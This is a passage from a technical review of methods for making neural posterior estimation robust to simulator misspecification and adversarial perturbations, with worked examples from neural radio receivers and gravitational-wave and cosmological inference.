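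Choosing the exponent usually means trying several values, each of which requires a new round of sampling. *Amortized Simulation-Based Inference in Generalized Bayes via Neural Posterior Estimation* (Sun, Nicholls and Lee, 2026) avoids the repeated sampling by giving the exponent to an NPE network as an extra input. One way to train the network is to reuse ordinary simulations with weights $p(x\mid\theta)^{\beta-1}$. For small exponents, a few improbable simulations get most of the weight, which makes training unstable. The alternative is to generate new training pairs by a random walk guided by a learned gradient, which takes more computation and adds its own errors.

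On four benchmark problems, the network came fairly close to reference samples from the same power posteriors. This comparison doesn't test whether a power posterior helps with corrupted data. Sun and colleagues also applied the network to real recordings from neurons, where the simulator is known to be imperfect and the true parameters are unknown. The posteriors hardly changed when the exponent was raised from 0.1 to 2. If a posterior were roughly Gaussian and determined mainly by the data, that increase would make it about 4.5 times narrower. Either the recordings contain little information about most of the parameters, or the network didn't learn the effect of the exponent.

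### Bounding the influence of each observation

To treat outliers differently from other data, one has to change the loss. *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* does this with weighted score matching. The score is the slope of the log density with respect to the data, $u_\theta(x)=\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\log p(x\mid\theta)$. For a single number $x$, the loss is

$$\ell(\theta;x)=w(x)^2\,u_\theta(x)^2+2\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\Big[w(x)^2\,u_\theta(x)\Big].$$

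Up to a constant, the average loss equals the squared difference between the model's score and that of the true distribution, weighted by $w^2$. The weight is

$$w(x)=(1+d^2)^{-1/\zeta},$$

where $d$ is the distance from the centre of the data in standard deviations. Estimators that outliers hardly affect supply the centre and the standard deviation. The experiments use $\zeta=1$, so an observation ten standard deviations out has a squared weight of about 0.0001.

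The method first trains a network on simulations to approximate the likelihood, then evaluates the loss from the network's derivatives at the observed data. To choose $\beta$, it resamples the observations many times and adjusts $\beta$ until the credible regions contain the original best fit at their nominal rate. A faster version restricts the form of the network and uses a Gaussian prior, which gives an explicit formula for the posterior.

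In the main theorem's data distribution, a fraction $\epsilon$ of the observations take a single corrupted value. The theorem concerns how fast the posterior density changes as $\epsilon$ rises from zero. Some corrupted values make this rate arbitrarily large under an ordinary neural likelihood. The weighted loss limits the rate for every corrupted value, including one that an attacker has chosen, provided the weights fall fast enough to offset the growth of the network's score. For a common type of normalising flow, the proof requires $\zeta\le1$, although earlier work on score matching mostly used $\zeta=2$.

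A bounded influence can still be large. Suppose clean observations have mean 0 and variance 1, and an attacker sets 10% of them to a value $c$. The posterior means below assume a large dataset, a flat prior and a weight function whose centre and scale stay at their clean values.

| Corrupted value $c$ | Ordinary posterior mean | Weighted posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
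| 2 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.0002 |

The weighted loss gives almost no weight to extreme values but makes the posterior more sensitive to corrupted values near the centre, which an attacker who knew the weights would choose.

The published tests used outliers far from the rest of the data. In one test, 100 observations came from a flexible four-parameter distribution, and ten of them were 50 units too low. The table shows the results of 20 repetitions.

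| Method | Coverage of 95% regions | Mean squared error | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural likelihood | 0% | 15.0 | 36 s |
| Earlier robust neural likelihood | 0% | 3.8 | 38 s |
| Weighted score matching | 100% | 5.5 | 163 s |
| Weighted score matching, explicit formula | 100% | 6.1 | 5 s |

The earlier robust method had the smallest error, but its posteriors were so narrow that they never covered the true parameters. The new regions covered them in all 20 runs, but regions with exactly 95% coverage would do so 36% of the time, so this doesn't prove that the new regions are too wide.

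In another test, the task was to infer four parameters of a radio channel from 100 recordings, ten of which contained only noise because of simulated antenna faults. The ordinary posterior badly underestimated one parameter, while the weighted posteriors stayed centred on the true values. In an epidemic model, the method also coped with undercounting in 5% of the case records and, separately, with heavy-tailed noise in 10%.

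All of these tests used random contamination of a minority of the data. The method needs no real data beyond the observations, but it assumes they are continuous and independent. It can miss part of a posterior with well-separated peaks. The paper leaves other kinds of misspecification, such as a shift of the whole distribution, to future work.

### Adjusting the summary of the data

Many NPE networks take a summary of the data as input, such as the mean and variance of 100 observations. A few outliers can move the summary to a value that clean simulations rarely produce. Khoo and colleagues leave the trained network unchanged and correct the summary before passing it in.

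Khoo and colleagues' method describes a dataset by its average features, where each feature is the cosine of a random combination of an observation's values. A second network learns from the original simulations to predict these averages from a summary. For real data, the algorithm computes the average features, then adjusts the data's actual summary step by step until the predicted features match the observed ones as closely as possible. The NPE network takes the result, which they call a minimum-distance summary, as its input.

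The protection comes from the cosines, which lie between −1 and 1. Changing one observation in 100 therefore moves each average by at most 0.02, however extreme the new value is. Khoo and colleagues prove that a vanishingly small amount of contamination changes the posterior only in proportion to that amount, wherever the corrupted value lies.

They tested the method by corrupting up to half of 100 observations. The tasks included inferring the parameters of a Gaussian model and of a random process over time, and inferring the shape of a molecule from electron-microscope images, some of which they replaced with pure noise. The adjusted summaries generally brought the posterior closer to the exact one or reduced the error in the parameters. The main results don't include coverage, so they don't show how much more reliable the stated confidence became.

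In the Gaussian test, performance also fell when a large share of the data was corrupted, and moderate outliers sometimes did more damage than extreme ones. The algorithm adjusts the summary only if the data look inconsistent with the model, and moderate outliers can pass this check.

In an epidemic test, a fixed weekend reporting delay corrupted a varying share of the records. The method improved on ordinary NPE but did worse than noisy NPE, which adds artificial errors to the simulations during training. Minimum-distance summaries require no extra simulations or labelled data, but they don't work with networks that take raw data, such as neural receivers.

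### Learning how the simulator is wrong

Noisy NPE depends on an assumed error model, like the receiver that includes a jammer in its likelihood. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (Kelly, Frazier and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that applies such a model after training. The method treats each observed summary as a simulated one plus an error, which is usually small but sometimes comes from a heavy-tailed distribution. It samples clean summaries that could have produced the observed one and passes them to the NPE network. The inferred errors also show which parts of the data the simulator fails to reproduce.

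O'Callaghan and colleagues learn the error model from real observations whose true parameters are unknown. They assume that a real observation equals a simulated one plus Gaussian noise with mean zero and an unknown covariance matrix, which may depend on the parameters. Their method, robust variational neural posterior estimation (RVNP), works in four steps:

1. Train one network to approximate the simulator's likelihood and another to approximate its posterior.
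2. Fit the covariance matrix and the posterior network together, so that the combined model makes the real observations as probable as possible.
3. Fix the covariance matrix and add noise drawn from it to the simulations.
4. Train the posterior network further on these noisy simulations.

Each task used 100,000 simulations and 10,000 "real" observations, which came from deliberately altered simulators. The table gives actual minus stated coverage, averaged over all confidence levels. Zero is ideal, and −0.5 means the regions never contain the true parameters.

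| Task | Mismatch | Ordinary NPE | Noisy NPE | RVNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour growth | Cells missing from tumour cores | −0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Epidemic | Weekend cases reported on Monday | −0.45 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Pendulum | Four times the expected noise | −0.45 | −0.21 | 0.19 |
| Spectra of stars | Stars unlike those the prior favours | −0.29 | −0.49 | 0.01 |

RVNP removed the overconfidence in all four tasks. For the epidemic, it also reduced the typical error of the posterior samples from 0.67 to 0.44 prior standard deviations, because the learned covariance gave less weight to the misleading summaries. For the pendulum, that error rose from 0.06 to 0.09, so the better coverage came from wider posteriors. When the simulator was correct, RVNP was somewhat underconfident, with a score of 0.13 compared with 0.02 for ordinary NPE.

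Each of these mismatches stayed the same between training and testing. RVNP failed on another fixed mismatch, in which the real pendulum gradually lost energy and the simulated one did not. It scored −0.47, the same as ordinary NPE. A damped pendulum resembles an undamped one with a smaller amplitude, so the real observations looked like simulations with a different parameter value.

A receiver can face the same ambiguity. Suppose an attacker shifts every symbol of $\pm1$ by 1.5 toward the opposite value. The received values then cluster around −0.5 and +0.5, exactly as they would if the channel had halved the signal. Every bit decision is wrong under the attack, whereas typical decisions are right if the channel halved the signal. The receiver cannot distinguish the two cases from any number of unlabelled signals, but it can do so using a few symbols it already knows.

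### Correcting the posterior with labelled examples

*Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (Ruhlmann, Arbel and colleagues, 2026) uses such examples. The method starts from an NPE network trained on 50,000 simulations and needs 10 to 1,000 real observations with known parameters. It runs the simulator with each observation's parameters to get a simulated counterpart.

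The method then learns two corrections. The first turns a real observation into a plausible simulated one, which the NPE network can interpret. The second moves the network's parameter samples toward the true parameters, and is necessary because the simulated observation may lack information that the real one contains. Both use flow matching, which trains a network to predict the direction from a starting point to its target at every position along the straight line between them. To correct a new sample, the algorithm follows the predicted directions in small steps.

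Ruhlmann and colleagues tested the method on a Gaussian model, a damped pendulum and two laboratory devices, a wind tunnel and a light tunnel. In the wind tunnel, they inferred the angle of a hatch from air pressure. In the light tunnel, they inferred the colour of a lamp and the effect of two polarising filters from camera images. The method generally produced more accurate posteriors than a network trained only on the labelled pairs, a simulation-trained network fine-tuned on them, and RoPE, which matches real observations to simulated ones. Its advantage was often clearest with 10 or 50 pairs.

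Calibration improved with more labelled pairs and was better than that of the two networks. RoPE looked better calibrated on the Gaussian task when there were few pairs, which Ruhlmann and colleagues attribute to its posteriors staying close to the prior. Their own method took five to six minutes to train per task. It has no bound on the remaining error, and severe mismatches in high dimensions may require many more labelled pairs. The mismatch in each test did not change, so the labelled pairs and the test data had the same fault.

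### The right width in the wrong place

Correcting a posterior's width can restore coverage while leaving the posterior in the wrong place. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to conformal prediction in *MA-SBI*, and it applies equally to power posteriors.

In an example from Ruhlmann and colleagues, real measurements scatter around the true parameter $\theta^*$, but the simulator adds a constant offset $\lambda$ to its output. The model can reproduce the real data perfectly with the parameter $\theta^*-\lambda$, so the posterior converges to that value as data accumulate, and checking how well the model fits the data would not reveal the error.

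With an offset of 1, a noise variance of 1 and 100 measurements, the centre of the 95% interval is off by 1, but the interval extends only 0.2 to either side. The interval from a power posterior reaches the true value only when the exponent is reduced to about 1/26, or about 1/2,600 with 10,000 measurements. Even then, the true value is at the edge of the interval, and the best estimate is still off by 1.

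Arunkumar and colleagues correct the location by subtracting a predicted offset from the observation before it reaches the NPE network. A small network predicts the offset from side information, such as a text describing the experimental conditions. Training this small network requires real observations paired with simulator runs at the same inputs. Their benchmarks supply these pairs automatically, but such pairs would be hard to obtain where the true parameters are unknown. The benchmarks also used one fixed shift for each of four conditions, whereas an attacker can vary the shift and provides no description of it.

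### From outliers to attackers

None of these studies tested its method against an optimised perturbation. The guarantees for weighted score matching and minimum-distance summaries hold even for the worst corrupted value, but only if a tiny share of the data is corrupted. A typical attack on a neural receiver instead changes many values slightly. At a PSR of −20 dB, the typical change is 0.1, while noise of variance 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.32. Hardly any received value would look like an outlier, so the weights would barely change.

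Both methods also need many observations of the same parameters. In a slot of radio data, each symbol carries different bits, and only quantities such as the channel and the noise power stay roughly constant across neighbouring cells. Robust inference could therefore help estimate the channel from the pilots if most pilots are clean. An attack concentrated on the pilots undermines this condition. If pilots fill two of the 14 time steps, an attacker with a PSR of −10 dB can add a perturbation with 70% of the signal's power to every pilot, and the centre of the data then moves with the attack.

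Pilots are also labelled examples, so a receiver could use them to learn a correction in every slot. This would work against a disturbance that affects both pilots and data. But an attacker who knows the pilot positions can disturb only the data, and the receiver then could not learn the needed correction from the pilots.

These methods are better suited to strong interference that affects a minority of antennas, frequencies or time steps. For example, if a base station measures the same quantity with 64 antennas and a jammer overwhelms six of them, the other 58 still determine the centre, and the six outliers get almost no weight.

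## Checking a posterior before acting on it

Another approach is to test the estimator's answer before using it, without changing the estimator. Elnashar's detect-and-rollback compares two receivers, but one can also compare a single receiver's answer with the signal it is meant to explain.

### Predicting the data from the answer

A posterior predictive check draws parameters from the network's posterior, runs the simulator on each and compares the results with the observation. If the two look different, either the posterior or the simulator is wrong. The attacked posteriors of Gloeckler and colleagues failed this check, but the attack was not designed to pass it.

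Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, notes that a posterior collapsed onto the single best-fitting parameter can pass perfectly. Suppose we estimate an unknown mean from 100 measurements with a noise variance of 1. The exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1, so new measurements predicted from it have a standard deviation of 1.005. Predictions from a posterior with zero width would have a standard deviation of 1.000, and no realistic test could distinguish the two. The check is therefore better at detecting a posterior in the wrong place than one that is too narrow.

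A receiver can do the equivalent by re-encoding the decoded message, passing the symbols through the estimated channel and subtracting the result from the received signal. If the message and the channel estimate are right, the residual contains only noise and whatever an attacker added.

Suppose a block has 1,000 symbols of $\pm1$, the channel is $h=1$ and the noise variance is 0.1. Without an attack, the sum of the squared residuals is about 100, with a standard deviation of 4.5. An attacker shifts 20 symbols by 1.5 toward the opposite value, using power equal to 4.5% of the signal's.

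| Result of decoding | Expected sum of squares | Standard deviations above normal |
|---|---|---|
| Right message | 145 | 10 |
| Wrong message, 100 symbols differ from those sent | 425 | 73 |
| Wrong message, only the 20 attacked symbols differ | 105 | 1.1 |

In the second row, a few wrong information bits change many parity bits when the receiver re-encodes them. Eighty of the re-encoded symbols differ from values that arrived undisturbed, so the failure is visible in the residual. A checksum would normally reject this block too.

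In the last row, the attacker attacks exactly the positions where two valid codewords differ. The attacked symbols lie near $-0.5$, closer to the wrong codeword than to the right one, so the wrong message fits the signal better than the true one. A check that raises a false alarm on 1% of clean blocks would catch only about 11% of these attacks. But the attacker has to know the transmitted codeword and find another that differs from it in only 20 positions. If the block has a checksum, both codewords must satisfy it.

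The first row shows that the receiver can also use the residual to detect an attack before it does any harm, because the residual contains the attacker's perturbation when decoding succeeds. Weak attacks are harder to detect. At a PSR of −20 dB, a perturbation spread over the whole block raises the sum by only 10, or 2.2 standard deviations, and the receiver must know the noise power to well within 10% to detect it.

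Gravitational-wave astronomers check their fits against measured noise rather than an assumed noise level. In *GWTC-5.0* (2026), a set of tests of general relativity, they subtract the best-fitting waveform from the data and look for any remaining signal that the detectors share. They then run the same analysis on 200 nearby stretches of noise. For two of the 72 new events, noise alone would leave as much residual signal only 3% of the time. Chance would produce about two such events among 72.

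A test for one particular disturbance is more sensitive than a test of the total residual. In the example at −20 dB, a receiver that knew the perturbation's pattern could measure the residual along that pattern, where the attack stands out by 10 standard deviations instead of 2.2. Anau Montel, Alvey and Weniger train networks to test for many simulated distortions at once and correct the result for the number of tests (*Tests for model misspecification in simulation-based inference*, 2024). This could work against an attacker who reuses one perturbation on many channels, but if the attacker keeps changing the pattern, the receiver has only the less sensitive test of the total residual.

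### Importance sampling

If the likelihood is computable, one can compare the network's posterior with the exact one without knowing the exact one in advance. Importance sampling draws parameters $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n$ from the network's posterior $q$ and gives each a weight:

$$w_i=\frac{p(y\mid\theta_i)\,p(\theta_i)}{q(\theta_i\mid y)}.$$

The numerator is proportional to the exact posterior, so equal weights mean that $q$ has the right shape wherever it put its samples. Unequal weights correct the samples toward the exact posterior, but if a few weights dominate, few samples effectively remain. The effective sample size and the efficiency are

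$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},\qquad \epsilon=\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n}.$$

If the network reproduces a Gaussian posterior with the right width but shifts it by $m$ standard deviations, the efficiency approaches $e^{-m^2}$. Shifts of one, two and three standard deviations give 37%, 1.8% and 0.01%. Small errors in many parameters can also add up to a low efficiency. For example, 15 independent parameters, each off by half a standard deviation, give 2.4%. The efficiency can therefore be low even when no single parameter is badly wrong.

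Overconfidence also lowers the efficiency. If the network's variance is less than half the exact variance, the weights have infinite variance, and the efficiency keeps falling as one draws more samples.

Importance sampling tests the posterior only where $q$ puts samples, so it can miss a large error elsewhere. If the exact posterior has two equal, well-separated peaks and the network reproduces one of them perfectly, the weights are equal and the efficiency is near 100%, although half of the posterior is missing. NPE's mode-covering loss discourages such omissions on simulated data but not on attacked inputs.

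### Black holes and an adversarial test

*Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (Dax, Green and colleagues, 2022) applied importance sampling to DINGO, an NPE network that infers the properties of merging black holes. Across 42 observed mergers, the median efficiency was 10.9% with one waveform model and 4.4% with another that takes more computation. For one event on which the network was noticeably inaccurate, reweighting reduced the average difference between its posterior and an MCMC reference from 0.009 to 0.0007 nats.

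The efficiency was often very low when the data violated the model's assumptions. It was about 0.001% on a stretch of data that contained a burst of detector noise and no signal.

Dax and colleagues also attacked the network with small perturbations of real data. These hardly changed its posterior, unlike the perturbations Gloeckler and colleagues used. Dax and colleagues credit the noisy training data and a first layer built from the patterns of clean signals, but they give no figures for this test.

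They then dropped the limit on the perturbation's size. Starting from random noise, they took 400 gradient steps to make the network return the same posterior as for GW150914, the first gravitational wave ever detected. The network's two posteriors were almost identical, but the efficiency was 0.006% for the fake signal and 1.48% for the real one. With 100,000 samples, those efficiencies give 6 and 1,480 effective samples.

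This was an easy case for the check because the fake data was visibly different from the real data and the attack did not take the weights into account. Efficiency can also be low without an attack. *Accurate and efficient simulation-based inference for massive black-hole binaries with LISA* (2026) reports efficiencies of 50%, 12% and 0.05% for three simulated sources. *Accelerated inference of microlensed gravitational waves with machine learning* (2025) reports a single effective sample when a network trained without lensing was given a signal distorted by gravitational lensing.

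Astronomers therefore use the efficiency to decide when a result needs more work, whatever the cause. *Eccentricity constraints disfavor single-single capture in nuclear star clusters* (2026) aims for at least 3,000 effective samples per event and switches to a conventional sampler if it can't reach them. In *Flexible Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation with Transformers* (2025), Kofler, Dax and colleagues used a new network to raise the median efficiency on events seen by three detectors from 1.4% to 4.2%. They also found an error in the 2022 study's likelihood that probably lowered its efficiencies, so the check depends on a correct likelihood as much as the final answer does.

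Importance sampling also can't reveal that the model leaves out an attacker. When an attacker shifts a transmitted $+1$ to $-0.5$, a network that returns the model's exact LLR of $-10$ passes the check with an efficiency of 100%.

A receiver can check a single symbol without sampling. If it has a reliable channel estimate, it can compute the likelihood of all 16 values of a 16-QAM symbol and compare the resulting LLRs with the network's. For a whole coded block, sampling fails if many bits are uncertain, because bits drawn separately almost never form a valid codeword and so get zero weight.

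### Recognising unfamiliar data

One can test whether the data resemble the training simulations instead of testing the posterior. Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024) prefer this approach in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* because a wrong posterior can look legitimate, which makes checks based on it unreliable.

One method adds a term to the NPE loss that makes the network's summaries of simulated data follow a standard Gaussian distribution. It then compares the summaries of new data with those of simulated data and raises an alarm if the difference is larger than in 95% of fresh simulations.

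In a model of decision times, replacing 10% of the responses with fast guesses raised this difference from 0.45 to 2.68. The distance between the network's posterior and an MCMC reference also rose, from 0.25 to 2.66. In a model of the COVID-19 epidemic, the test detected three kinds of faulty simulation in 99.8%, 79% and 63% of cases when given a single time series, and almost always when given five. An attack on one observation would be closer to the single-series case, where detection is harder.

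The test can detect only what the summaries record. When Schmitt and colleagues inferred two means from Gaussian data, the test missed a wrong noise level if the network used two summaries. It detected the error with four summaries, but the estimates of the means also degraded more. Their error measure covers only those estimates, so it doesn't show whether the two-summary network's posteriors had the right width, which depends on the noise level.

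Disagreement between networks is another warning sign. *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025) describes networks that performed about equally well on simulations but gave very different posteriors for the observed galaxies.

*Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (Li, Vehtari and colleagues, 2024) combines a test for unfamiliar data with slower methods. The workflow accepts the network's posterior for datasets that pass the test and applies importance sampling to the rest. If the largest importance weights are too extreme for a reliable correction, it then runs MCMC on that dataset. The table shows the results for 15,000 participants in an online psychology experiment.

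| Step | Datasets accepted | Time per accepted dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Network and test for unfamiliar data | 13,498 of 15,000 | 0.4 s, mostly training |
| Importance sampling | 827 of 1,502 | 3 s |
| MCMC | 554 of 675 | 57 s |

The whole procedure took 11 hours, compared with an estimated 193 hours for MCMC on every dataset. However, the order of the steps is a weakness against an attacker, because data that pass the first test skip the more reliable steps. Li and colleagues suggest sending every dataset to importance sampling when accuracy is critical.

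### A false sign of new physics

A disturbance can mislead a network while leaving conventional statistics almost unchanged. In *Plausible Adversarial Attacks on Direct Parameter Inference Models in Astrophysics*, Horowitz and Melchior (2022) trained a network that takes maps of dark matter and infers two cosmological parameters, the density of matter and how strongly it clumps. They ran 10,000 coarse simulations and used 70% of them for training.

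They perturbed the maps in two ways. One was an ordinary white-box attack of ten gradient steps. The other changed each map by a smooth function of its density, as a miscalibrated detector might. They tuned this function by hand to mislead the network and matched the overall size of the change to the attack's.

Both disturbances shifted the inferred parameters by about two standard deviations in the example, enough to suggest new physics where there was none. The power spectrum, which measures how much structure a map has at each scale and is the usual basis for such estimates, changed by less than 0.1%, far less than it naturally varies between maps. The disturbances would therefore hardly have shown up in a standard analysis.

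The average KL divergence between disturbed and clean posteriors was 1.05 for the attack and 0.98 for the simulated fault. If the posterior's width stayed the same, these values would correspond to shifts of about 1.4 standard deviations. Physicists usually require five before they claim a discovery, so a misleading hint is a greater risk than a false discovery. Horowitz and Melchior tested only one network, and they didn't look for disturbances that would cause errors in inference from the power spectrum but not in the network's output.

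The study also shows that a predictive check can miss a false answer if it compares simulated and observed maps only by their power spectra, because the spectrum predicted from that answer may lie within the natural variation. Comparing the network's estimate with one from the power spectrum can also miss the error, because the power-spectrum estimate may be too imprecise to contradict the network's.

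### Attackers who know the check

The main objection to all these checks is that an attacker can include them in the search. If $A(\delta)$ measures the damage to the posterior and $C(\delta)$ measures how suspicious the data look to the check, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ A(\delta)-\lambda\,C(\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the importance of passing the check. Feng and colleagues defeated most detectors based on Bayesian uncertainty by a similar two-stage search. Neither Dax and colleagues nor Gloeckler and colleagues optimised their attacks against a check, and Schmitt and colleagues tested faulty simulations rather than attacks.

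The test by Schmitt and colleagues looks especially vulnerable because the posterior depends on the data only through the summaries. An attacker who moves the summaries to values typical of different parameters fools the network and the test at once. Fooling one hardly conflicts with fooling the other, and both depend on the same learned network, which may have many vulnerabilities.

Checks that use the physical model are harder to evade. An attack passes a residual check on the full signal only if the attacked data fit the wrong answer, as in the example with 20 symbols. It passes importance sampling only if the network's posterior matches the exact posterior wherever the network puts its samples. The attacker then gains little from the network's sensitivity and has to move the exact posterior or make the network miss one of its peaks. In the digit task of Gloeckler and colleagues, the exact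 posterior hardly moved, so the attacker would probably have had to choose between doing damage and passing the check. In their epidemic task, it moved substantially, so a damaging attack could more easily pass.

These checks therefore mainly limit the errors that a neural approximation adds. They don't remove errors caused by a model that omits the attacker, and they lose their advantage if the likelihood, the noise power or the channel estimate is wrong.

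| Check | What it relies on | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Residual of a re-encoded message | Code, channel estimate and noise power | One encoding and one subtraction per received value |
| Predictive check | Simulator | One simulation per posterior sample |
| Importance sampling | Likelihood and prior | 3 s per accepted dataset for Li and colleagues, 5 to 10 minutes per event for Kofler and colleagues, up to 10 hours for Dax and colleagues |
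| Test for unfamiliar data | Simulations and, usually, a learned summary | About 2 to 6 milliseconds per dataset for Li and colleagues, including drawing the posterior samples |

Only the residual check looks fast enough for a base station, which has at most a millisecond per 5G slot. The slower checks suit scientific data, or recordings that engineers examine after a suspected attack.

An attacker can also target the check itself. Data that fail it trigger a slower method or a retransmission, so an attacker who can't produce a confident error can still cause delays by making ordinary signals fail the check.
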